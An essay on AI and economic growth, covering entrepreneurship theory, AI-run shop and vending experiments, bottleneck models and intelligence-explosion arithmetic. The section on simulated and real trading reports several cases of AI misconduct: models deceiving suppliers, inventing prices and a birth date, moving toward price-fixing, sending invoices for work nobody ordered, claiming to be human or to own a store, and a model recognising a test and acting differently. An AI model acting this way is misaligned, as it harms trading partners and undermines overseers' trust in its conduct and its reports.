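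Asterisk concludes that ideas have become harder to sell, and cites a study as evidence that less productive firms have been gaining market share from more productive ones. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington think tank, describes the same study differently. In its account, firms still turn ideas into growth about as well as they used to, but something else is slowing all firms, whether or not they have new ideas. EIG suggests that good methods spread more slowly between firms, that a slower-growing workforce leads to fewer start-ups, and that large firms use political connections to keep competitors out. It also cites a finding that federal regulation alone cannot explain the decline.

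Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because changes in the law or in company strategy can increase their number without any more inventing. The evidence from chips holds up against Asterisk's objection, because transistor counts measure a technical achievement directly and chip makers had plenty of eager customers. Crop yields are weaker evidence for Bloom's side, since they depend on what farmers plant.

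Both sides could be right if each improvement in chips needs more research than the last, while firms in the rest of the economy grow more slowly for reasons unrelated to research. AI that could do research cheaply would directly help improve chips. But Fort's results suggest that AI's ideas would matter less to the economy as a whole unless new firms could also win customers from established ones.

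## Can AI do the work of an entrepreneur?

Entrepreneurs start the new firms that can win customers from established ones. Economists have long disagreed about what entrepreneurs contribute beyond the work of inventors and managers, and each of the main theories implies a different weakness that AI would have in the role.

### Four theories of the entrepreneur

Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), distinguished risk from uncertainty. A champagne maker who knows what share of the bottles will burst can treat the breakage as an ordinary cost. Nobody can calculate the odds that a new kind of battery will sell, because there is no long record of similar cases. Somebody has to judge whether it will, promise the workers fixed wages, and take the profit or loss. An AI can make the judgement, but it has no money of its own to cover a loss.

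Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1911 that entrepreneurs carry out "new combinations", such as a new product, production method or market, which they need not have invented. He distinguished this from expanding what already exists, since adding more mail coaches would never produce a railway. A machine could list thousands of combinations, but it would need people's cooperation to carry one out, and Schumpeter thought much of the difficulty was their resistance to anything unfamiliar. In 1942 he predicted that teams of specialists would turn innovation into routine and leave the entrepreneur little to do. Automated research would take that trend further.

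*Competition and Entrepreneurship* (1973) by Israel Kirzner describes the entrepreneur as someone who notices opportunities that others have overlooked. He distinguishes this alertness from search. A buyer searching for the best price knows what information she lacks, whereas an alert person notices something she wasn't looking for. Software already searches far better than people do. It is less clear how often an AI working on an assigned task would notice a better opportunity outside it.

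Friedrich Hayek's essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) is about knowledge of particular times and places, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. This knowledge is scattered among people who may never write it down, and prices reflect only part of it. An AI connected to a firm's sales records and email would have some of this knowledge. But a supplier has good reason not to reveal the lowest price it would accept, and customers may not know what they would pay for a product until somebody offers it.

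### Can a machine disagree with its data?

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that AI cannot replace human decisions under uncertainty. Their argument has roughly four premises:

1. The most valuable business ideas contradict what most people believe. If everyone saw the value, competitors would already have bid up the price of whatever the idea requires.
2. AI predicts from past data, so it favours what the data already support.
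3. Past data say little in favour of a truly new idea and may count against it.
4. People can start from a theory of how something might work, then run experiments to produce the missing data.

Their best example is powered flight. Around 1900, prominent scientists thought it impractical, and a long record of crashes supported them. The Wright brothers broke the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and tested solutions to each. A language model trained on everything written at the time would probably have repeated the scientists' view.

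The second premise fairly described early language models, but the models of 2026 also learn from whether their own attempts succeed, which can reward a correct answer that most texts contradict. AI can create new knowledge, which Felin and Holweg denied. The mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of such models, and AI has also found counterexamples to open conjectures. AI can also do much of what the fourth premise reserves for people. For example, GPT-5 designed its own protein experiments at Ginkgo and learned from the results.

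The part of the argument that survives is that a theory about what customers will want is harder to check than a proof, because it can be confirmed only by spending money on it, often for years. There is also some evidence that models conform too easily, since no model in Evans's survey suggested unprompted that an effect might not exist. But holding an unpopular theory does not make a person right. Samuel Langley also believed in powered flight and spent $50,000 of government money on it, but his aircraft fell into the Potomac twice in 1903.

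The first premise causes a problem even for an AI with perfect judgement. If every competitor can rent the same model and it gives them all the same idea, the idea is no longer contrarian. An advantage would then have to come from speed or from knowledge the others lack, such as the scattered facts Hayek described.

### Advice for small businesses in Kenya

Early evidence on AI in business came from using it as an adviser. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with small business owners in Kenya. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, half of the 640 owners could ask a GPT-4 assistant for advice on WhatsApp from May to November 2023. The owners worked in trades such as food, farming and car washing, and 80% had never used generative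 AI.

The trial found no clear average effect on revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a better adviser might offer fewer bad ideas. Still, the weaker owners seem to have lacked the judgement to pick the advice that suited their business.

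### A shop run by Claude

In 2025 Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco lunchroom. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, built the equipment and stocked the shelves. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money in its first phase. Employees talked Claude into selling them tungsten cubes at a large loss. At one point Claude claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

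For the second phase, Anthropic used newer versions of Claude and gave the shopkeeper a web browser, customer records and a list of what each item cost. Weekly losses became rare. One of the most useful changes was a simple procedure that required Claude to research prices and delivery times before quoting them.

Anthropic also added a second AI as chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the executive approved requests for leniency toward customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots, much as Hanson expected copies of one mind to do.

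Claude had become competent with honest customers but was still easy to manipulate. It was ready to agree a price for onions to be delivered months later until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, it offered an employee $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage, to act as a guard. Someone else persuaded it, without evidence, that colleagues had voted for his choice of name for the new chief executive, and Claude then announced that a human employee had been elected to the job. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who had their own machine, got it to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them act more like friends than traders.

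### A simulated year of trading

Simulations let testers repeat a long period of business under the same rules. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) gave models a simulated vending machine to run. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated orders as delivered before they had arrived, and could not restock the machine. After about 18 simulated days it declared the business closed, and it later sent an email protesting the fees still being charged.

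Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is harder. Each model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to increase it. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go bankrupt, and customers may demand refunds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the September 2026 ranking with an average of $15,515. The best models now work steadily through the whole year, a great improvement since 2025. They also tend to be good at finding cheap suppliers or bargaining with expensive ones.

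According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn $63,000. Astra's balance was about a quarter of that. The estimate comes from a calculation ($206 a day for 302 days), not from people playing the game. The record has risen by about $822 a month. At that pace, AI would need nearly five more years to reach $63,000.

Memory remains a weakness. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 earned less when set to think harder. It wrote about five times as much reasoning text and had to condense its memory more than twice as often, and Andon Labs suspects that it forgot useful details each time. *AutoVend* (2026) tests a different skill by giving models a network of vending machines and charging them for every restocking visit. Four of the five models did worse than a simple inventory rule, though a model free to write its own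 software could in principle use such a rule too.

Simulations also become less informative as models learn to recognise them. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked 12th in November, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recalled the paper about the test, treated a supplier's bankruptcy and customers' complaints as suspected tricks, and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its low rank may therefore be weak evidence of how it would treat a real supplier.

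Models that knew they would be judged only on their bank balance have also behaved much worse than the generous shopkeeper. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three deceived suppliers. Opus made up past prices to bargain with, and Sol kept goods it had not paid for. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, noted that fixing prices with competitors might break American law, but later moved towards doing it anyway. A real firm that traded like this could lose its suppliers or end up in court. An AI shopkeeper therefore needs to be less gullible and also to stay honest when cheating would be profitable.

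### Real money and real customers

In the summer of 2026, seven AI models each got a computer, $300 and instructions to make as much money as possible. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that after 72 hours they had earned nothing from customers. They had sent 2,797 emails, many of them spam, and two of the models had sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work nobody had ordered. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. The models could build websites and services quickly, but these attracted only 11 real visitors, and most of the models chose to stay inactive for more than half the time.

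Andon Labs began a more careful test on 30 November. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, three models founded five businesses each, with $1,000 and a bank account per business. The rules barred them from contacting strangers to make sales and required them to deliver within 24 hours. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a loss for each of the 15 businesses.

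| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first by spending very little. It calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy, which Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). Claude found things people would pay for, mainly energy reports for builders and printed programmes for funerals. Its five businesses spent about $1,710 and took in $698, for a loss of $1,013.

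Claude turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640. If the extra orders had cost nothing to fill, Claude's businesses would then have almost broken even. This estimate leaves out the cost of running the model, which Andon Labs did not publish. The comparison is also harsh, since few people make a profit in the first three days of a business. The test is therefore better evidence about how the models behave than about whether their businesses could have succeeded.

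In a longer test, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease for a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and gave $100,000 to Luna, an agent built on Claude, which chose the stock, set the prices and picked the staff. The shop opened in April 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that by August it had made sales but no profit. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and recommended dismissing the employee only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules.

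Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told reporters that Luna could do each task of running a shop but might lack "a strategic element", according to the Retail Owners Institute. Early on, Luna had bought too many candles. Andon Labs' café in Stockholm had a better start, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), which appeared about two weeks after the café opened. However, some customers of an AI-run café presumably come to see the AI, and that novelty would not attract customers if such cafés were common.

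### Ability and standing

Some obstacles in the December test were unrelated to business skill. Online forms asked for a date of birth, which an AI does not have. Gemini invented one twice, while Claude refused to give a false date. Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business and asked for human help 21 times.

These are limits of standing, meaning what the law and other people allow an AI to do, so they would remain even if the AI were an excellent trader. An AI cannot at present own shares or be sued for a debt. Delaware, where many American companies register, requires every company director to be a human being, and Britain requires at least one human director. An automated system can make a contract, but the contract binds the person or firm using the system. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed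 about a discount, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Luna does not legally own or operate Andon Market, though it said in an interview with Sherwood News that it did both. Andon Labs holds the lease and employs the staff, who have guaranteed pay. People at the company reviewed and carried out the dismissal.

Theories of entrepreneurship differ on whether this arrangement leaves the entrepreneur's work to people. Knight thought that the most important judgement in a large firm was choosing whom to trust with the other decisions. By that standard, Andon Labs is the entrepreneur, because it picked the AI and stands to lose the $100,000. Luna could more easily count as an entrepreneur under the theories of Schumpeter, who assigned the risk to whoever lends the money, and Kirzner, whose pure entrepreneur need not own anything.

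The law could change, and lawyers have looked for ways around it. In the 2010s the American legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued that software might control a limited liability company that has no human members, though other scholars doubt that courts would allow it. An AI that controlled a company's money could pay ordinary debts, which is what most creditors want, and limited liability already protects human founders from losing everything. Fraud and dangerous products are a more serious problem, because a court can send a human director to prison for them, and no comparable threat is known to restrain an AI.

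Even if the legal barriers are removed, people may not trust an AI entrepreneur when a lot is at stake. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents bought and sold real belongings for the company's employees without asking them to approve each deal, so people seem willing to delegate small trades among colleagues. But a carmaker that commits to buying battery cells for ten years needs a supplier that will still exist to pay for a recall, and might want to know who runs it. There is little direct evidence on whether investors would refuse an AI founder, because no AI can legally be one.

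### One founder with many agents

If standing were the only obstacle, a few people could provide it for many AI-run businesses. Suppose each of Astra's 21 requests had taken a person ten minutes. That is 42 minutes per business over 77 hours, or about an hour and a half a week, so one person working 40 hours a week could oversee about 26 businesses. That person would probably run out of money before running out of time. If each business needed $100,000, as Andon Market did, she would have to find $2.6 million, and she would be responsible for the mistakes of all 26 businesses.

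Some very small firms were extremely successful even before generative AI. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012. More recently, Maor Shlomo single-handedly started Base44, which makes a tool for building software with AI. He sold it to the website company Wix for about $80 million in June 2025, when it was about six months old and had eight employees. But people hear about these firms because they succeeded. The United States had nearly 30 million businesses without employees in 2022, and their average revenue was under $60,000.

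Broader data suggest that founding a company alone is becoming more common. Carta, which keeps ownership records for American start-ups, found that the share with a single founder rose from about 24% in 2019 to 36% in the first half of 2025. Some of the increase came before AI could do much of a founder's work, so it cannot all be due to AI. Investors appeared more cautious than founders about solo founding, since companies with one founder made up a smaller share of those that raised venture capital.

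Jason Greenberg and Ethan Mollick studied companies that began with crowdfunding campaigns, and found that those started by one person lasted longer than those started by teams and did not earn less. Their data predate today's AI. The findings suggest that a second founder's judgement is often not essential, but these founders had persuaded the public to pay for their product before they built it.

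Nearly all of this evidence comes from software and small consumer products, which one person can sell without building a factory. A battery maker such as A123 needs outside investors to pay for its factories. AI agents could prepare the plans and the pitch, but investors would still have to decide whether to trust somebody with the money.

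## How does the remaining human work affect economic growth?

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Growth did not speed up even as machines took over threshing, typing, spot-welding and almost all arithmetic. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) considers two possibilities for AI. It might raise growth substantially by automating the search for new ideas, or it might be the latest in a series of great inventions that keep growth from falling below 2%. Which happens depends largely on what work people still have to do.

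### Automating most tasks, or all of them

Charles Jones worked out the standard explanation with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, the economist who later modelled how AI speeds up research. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), they describe an economy that needs many different tasks, none of which can fully replace another. Suppose that each year machines take over a fixed fraction x of the tasks people still do. In the long run, output per person then grows at the rate

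g = x / (1 − σ)

where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.3, automating 1.4% of the remaining tasks each year produces growth of 2%. After a century people would do only a quarter of the tasks they started with, and growth would still be 2%.

Growth continues because workers can concentrate on fewer tasks and get more of each one done. It does not accelerate, because the work machines do becomes cheap and plentiful, so more of it adds little.

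Under full automation, by contrast, machines can build more machines without human labor. Suppose every $100 of machines produces $40 of output a year, the economy reinvests a fifth of it, and $5 of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 3% a year. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, the stock grows by 11% a year, and another doubling raises this to 27%. Steady technological progress is therefore enough to make the growth rate rise without end.

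If machines do all the research too, progress speeds up, and in some versions of the model output becomes infinite by a fixed date. No real economy could produce infinite output, so something missing from the model, such as a shortage of energy or land, would have to stop the acceleration.

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the American economist William Baumol explained why the things that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of spending. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, who either make shirts or cut hair. At first, each worker can make one shirt or do one haircut a day. Everyone earns the same wage, and people always want equal numbers of shirts and haircuts. Then machines let each shirtmaker produce more shirts a day.

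| Shirts per worker per day | Workers making shirts | Workers cutting hair | Shirts and haircuts produced per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 of each |
| 10 | 9 | 91 | 91 of each |
| 100 | 1 | 99 | 99 of each |
| No limit | 0 | 100 | 100 of each |

The first tenfold improvement in shirt-making raises output by 82% and the second by only 9%. After both, the price of a haircut has risen from one shirt to 100. Economists call this a cost disease, but hairdressers can now afford almost twice as many shirts and haircuts, even though they work no faster than before.

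Real economies show the same pattern. In his 2026 talk, Benjamin Jones contrasts farming, where one combine harvester can bring in millions of pounds of corn in a day, with restaurants, which work much as they did 50 years ago. Americans now spend far more on eating out than on computers. Although the cost of computing has fallen enormously, total factor productivity has only tripled in five decades.

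AI could weaken Baumol's cost disease if it raises productivity in the industries that have improved slowly so far. Many of these are services that depend on thinking, such as medical diagnosis and legal work, and Benjamin Jones sees this as a reason for optimism. Productivity would be harder to raise in haircutting, restaurants and construction.

### What if automation had stopped in 1950?

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how much of past growth came from automation. Their model lets either machines or people do each task:

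Yᵢ = ψₖᵢ · Kᵢ + ψₗᵢ · Lᵢ

Here Yᵢ is how much of task i gets done, Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the machines and workers assigned to it, and the two ψ (psi) terms are how productive each is at that task. Firms use machines or workers, whichever is cheaper. The tasks combine with an elasticity of 0.3, which implies stronger bottlenecks than the value of 0.5 that Benjamin Jones uses for research.

A firm hands a task to machines when the two options cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and people mostly don't. A graduate today would probably be little better at inverting a matrix without a computer than a graduate in 1950. Productivity growth is therefore

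TFP growth = baseline + sₖ · (machine improvement − human improvement)

where sₖ is the share of income that goes to the owners of machines and other capital. For American private business since 1950, the baseline is −0.1% a year, the capital share averages 0.35 and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Together these account for the actual growth of 1.2% a year.

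Jones and Tonetti estimated the share of tasks that machines had taken over by asking ChatGPT to list essential tasks and judge how far firms had automated each one in different years. Based on its answers, that share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti also assume that the next tasks to be automated use at least as much labour as the average remaining task, which is likely if machines tend to be good at what people find hard.

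They then calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had not taken over any new tasks, at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. The tasks that machines already did in 1950 would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell to nearly zero, like the spending on shirts in Baumol's economy, so further improvements to those machines would have been worth almost nothing.

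The estimate is uncertain. It falls to 57% if the elasticity is 0.1 and rises to 134% if it is 0.5. A figure of 134% would mean that productivity fell after 1950. The estimate depends even more on ChatGPT's answers. If firms automated tasks at half the rate ChatGPT reported, the data show only that machines improved at least 0.1 points a year faster than people, and automation may have contributed very little. The list also leaves out any work that did not exist in 1950, including much of what people do now.

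Computers' share of income in American private business is better evidence for bottlenecks. It fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, although firms use computers far more. We would expect this if the elasticity is below one, since prices then fall faster than use grows. Most of the recent spending on AI chips came too late to appear in these data.

### How much is infinite software worth?

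The same model gives a simple answer to what would happen if some tasks became free and unlimited while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks now account for a share s of the economy's costs, GDP rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

| Tasks that become unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
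| A third of the economy | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of the economy | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |

Unlimited software would make the United States about 2% richer if the elasticity is 0.5, and less than 1% richer if it is 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's figure.

By one estimate, cognitive work accounts for about a third of the economy, so perfect AI would raise GDP by just under a fifth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a similar gain of 19%, from an essay in which Charles Jones puts cognitive labour at half of all inputs. The two results agree only because the essay's figure corresponds to a lower elasticity of substitution, 0.2.

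The formula understates these gains in one respect, because it assumes that people who lose their work to AI do no other work. If all of them moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the 19% gain from automating a third of the economy would become about 48%, even with no extra machinery. Retraining accountants as electricians would take years, so 19% is closer to the immediate effect and 48% is closer to what might follow.

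### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth when automation and research reinforce each other. The economy spends part of its output on research, which improves machines much more than people. Better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They assume that people get 0.5% better at each task every year, a figure they chose by introspection.

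| | AI continues past patterns | The whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth of income per person | 2% at the start, 2.5% by 2075 | 4.2% at the start, over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Effect on income | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

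The second simulation is useful mainly as a test of how strong the bottlenecks are. It does not describe a path from today's economy, because it starts with growth at twice its historical rate. Even when machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, the explosion takes about 40 years, because people still do some essential tasks until near the end.

Growth in the distant future depends on a number the paper calls Φ (phi), which measures how strongly extra output leads to still more output through research and automation. If Φ is below one and the population grows at rate n, growth per person eventually settles at

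g = Φ · n / (1 − Φ)

The first simulation has a Φ of 0.95 and population growth of 1%, which gives eventual growth of 19% a year. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9%, and if Φ is above one, growth has no limit. A small error in the data could therefore greatly change the long-run forecast. The forecast for the next few decades is much less sensitive. If past patterns continue, growth looks almost the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or leave 3% of them to people forever.

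The paper is marked as preliminary, and its estimates have changed a lot. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026) summarises a February talk in which the two economists attributed only about half of past growth to automation. The 87% figure comes from a late March draft. By May, slides by Charles Jones showed growth reaching 13% in the faster scenario, which he now called "Moore's Law Everywhere". Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) gives 2040 as the date for this. The slower scenario has hardly changed since March.

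Bayesian Investor also reports that the elasticity is now 0.2. On the March data, that would put automation's contribution to past growth between 57% and 87%. A lower elasticity should slow future growth, so other inputs to the faster scenario must also have changed.

### Bottlenecks within bottlenecks

Benjamin Jones points out that bottlenecks are nested. Slow experiments can hold back battery research, and then slow progress in other industries can limit what better batteries do for the whole economy.

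If AI raises productivity growth from 1% to 10% a year in industries that receive half of all spending, and leaves it at 1% in the others, overall growth initially rises to 5.5%. But as the fast industries' products get cheaper, their share of spending shrinks. If the elasticity of substitution between industries is 0.5, overall growth falls to 3.3% after 25 years and about 2% after 50. Similarly, someone cured of cancer can still die of heart disease or dementia, so a large increase in lifespan requires progress against many diseases.

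He concludes that a tenfold acceleration would require AI to overcome bottlenecks in most fields of research. Even a much smaller acceleration, from 1.8% growth a year to 2.6%, would make people 37% richer after 40 years than they would otherwise have been. Benjamin Jones compares its effect over 150 years to three Industrial Revolutions. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, growth approaches 2.6% a year in the 2070s.

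GDP also leaves out some of what AI might achieve. Conversable Economist suggests that several more decades of healthy life could matter more to people than any effect on total output.

### Pay for the work that is left

The bottlenecks that slow growth can also protect wages, because buyers have to pay well for work that is both essential and scarce. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists now than there were then, and they earn more. Charles Jones explains that reading scans is only part of their job, and that automating three quarters of a job's tasks can make the rest more valuable. Automating all the tasks lowers pay instead, so he expects Uber drivers to earn less because of self-driving cars.

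Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens to wages when AI can do everything. He divides work into two kinds. Growth cannot continue indefinitely without bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, making deliveries and doing research. It can continue without any increase in supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality and design. His model rests on two premises:

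- AI can do every kind of work, including physical work, for some finite amount of computing. Where the work is physical, "computing" also includes the energy that the machines need.
- The supply of computing grows without limit.

Under these premises, machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. People can still do some of it, but their wage settles at

W = A · α

where A is the output that one more unit of computing produces and α is the computing needed to replace an hour of the person's work. If an hour on one chip adds $2 of output, and replacing an electrician for an hour takes 20 chips, electricians earn $40 an hour. A firm would not pay more, because it could use the chips instead.

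Wages do not collapse, because computing always has other valuable uses. In Restrepo's model, average wages even end up higher than before AGI, but they stop rising with the economy, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Supplementary work does not prevent this, because it stays entirely human only where people accept less than the cost of replacing them with machines.

Labour's share could take a long time to fall that far. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second and the human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. If replacing a person takes as much computing as a brain does, replacing 8 billion people would take 80,000 to 8 million times today's capacity. Reaching that level would take 16 to 23 years even if capacity doubled every year. It would take less time if AI needed less computing than a brain.

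*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds physical tasks that are much harder to automate. In its example, physical work needs ten million times as much computing as cognitive work, and the supply of computing grows by 22% a year. Machines can do all the cognitive work after about 12 years and all the physical work after 92. In the decades between, workers receive half of all income. AI computing has recently grown much faster than 22% a year. If it doubled every year, machines could do all the cognitive work after about 3 years and all the physical work after about 27.

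Restrepo lets the amount of computing needed to automate a task vary from task to task, although Bara attributes the difference between the models to Restrepo's assuming it is the same for all tasks. In Bara's example, labour's share still falls to zero in the end. The share stays positive only if some essential physical task is impossible for machines, or if computing power stops growing before there is enough to automate it.

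The elasticity then determines how much workers receive. Bara's constant share depends on an elasticity of one. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, people who do the last essential tasks would eventually receive almost everything.

| What machines can eventually do | Pay for the remaining work | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| All essential work, with unlimited computing (Restrepo) | Settles at the computing cost of replacing the worker | Falls towards zero |
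| All but some essential tasks, with an elasticity of one (Bara) | Rises with output | Stays constant |
| All but some essential tasks, with an elasticity of 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | Rises with output, which in the end grows only as fast as people improve | Approaches 100% |
| More and more tasks, but never quite all of them (Jones and Tonetti) | Rises with output | Stays at about 63% |

A high labour share of income would not help every worker. If the last human tasks are nursing and electrical repair, an analyst who has lost her job benefits only if she can learn to do one of them.

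People may also keep some work that machines could do, because it is too rare to be worth automating. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) models training an AI for a task as a fixed cost, like setting up a laboratory robot, so the AI's advantage over people depends on how much of that task there is to do. Restrepo's formula does not include this fixed cost. Cheaper training, or one AI that could learn many tasks without separate training, would leave people with less of this work.

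### Objections to the slow forecasts

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, doubts that Jones and Tonetti's model will change any optimist's mind, because little in it is specific to AI. In their model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern. Coey expects companies to direct innovation at the bottlenecks instead, since the largest profits are there.

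But companies have long had this incentive. Anyone who automated teaching, nursing or building could have become very rich, and the historical data already include whatever such efforts achieved. The objection would be stronger if AI made research so cheap that companies could aim far more of it at these tasks than before.

Coey also suggests treating AI as a new kind of labour that firms can expand through investment, rather than as ordinary machinery. This distinction could matter a great deal for how quickly AI takes over tasks. It matters less once AI is doing them, because Jones and Tonetti already allow machines to replace people completely in any task they can perform. A billion digital workers who could do only cognitive tasks would still leave the economy short of nurses and electricians.

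Coey also objects that the model does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI improving itself. *GATE* (2025) comes closer to how AI companies see automation. In its model, the range of tasks AI can perform grows with computing power and better algorithms, so automation does not have to follow the pace of the past 70 years.

Machines might also make people better at the tasks they keep. Jones and Tonetti's model assumes this never happens, but Coey thinks many bottleneck tasks may be joint work. For example, a nurse could treat more patients if AI warned her which ones were getting worse. Jones and Tonetti could reply that watching and treating are separate tasks, and that she is no faster at treating. But some work is hard to divide this way, and helping people do it better could have a large long-run effect. If people always keep some essential tasks, growth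 eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which the simulation sets at 0.5% a year. If AI raised that rate to 2%, the economy would keep growing at its historical pace.

Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but disputes the dates. He expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and the economy to be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. The elasticity between tasks would then matter much less, because people would no longer be the bottleneck. He also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, which is too early to show a recent break in the trend.

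The two forecasts imply very different speeds of automation. By ChatGPT's count, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. Machines would be doing half of these by about 2064 at the historical rate of 1.7% a year, or by 2040 at the computer industry's rate of about 4%. Bayesian Investor expects machines to take over nearly all the tasks that growth requires by 2030.

His main evidence is METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, which he extends from computer work to physical work without a comparable record for robots. Charles Jones cites self-driving cars as a reason for caution. A driverless car won a desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2005, and more than 20 years later self-driving cars are still spreading. But that is only one technology, and for most of those years engineers had nothing like today's general AI. Even if the robots arrive on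 schedule, Bayesian Investor expects other limits on growth to remain, such as energy supply.

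## Could AI remove the remaining limits itself?

Forecasts of slow growth assume that machines will keep taking over tasks at roughly the historical pace. Some AI researchers expect AI to break that pattern in two steps. First, AI that does AI research would produce far better AI, an intelligence explosion. The better AI would then work out how to build capable robots, run experiments faster and expand production, removing the physical limits soon after the cognitive ones. There is much less evidence about the second step, which has to happen in laboratories and factories, than about the first, which could happen almost entirely on computers.

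### When AI research speeds itself up

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues object that it might not, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Chan and colleagues describe the contest between these two forces with the equation

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) · E^λ

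Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, better software means more or better AI researchers on the same chips, so Chan and colleagues let E grow in proportion to A. What happens next depends on the returns to research effort:

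r = λ / β

Progress accelerates if r is above one, stays steady if r equals one, and fades if r is below one. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for three fields of AI research, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01. At these values, when software doubles in quality, the larger workforce multiplies research output by 2^1.40, or 2.64, while harder problems divide the growth rate by 2^1.01, or 2.01. The growth rate therefore rises by 31%, and the next doubling takes 76% as long.

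Better software currently halves the computing needed to train a model of given ability about every 4.5 months. If the first halving takes that long and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, nine halvings take about 17 months. Progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what takes a year at today's pace takes about five weeks. With β held at one, the same method puts the time to reach a tenfold speedup at about two and a half years if r is 1.2 and about nine months if r is 1.9.

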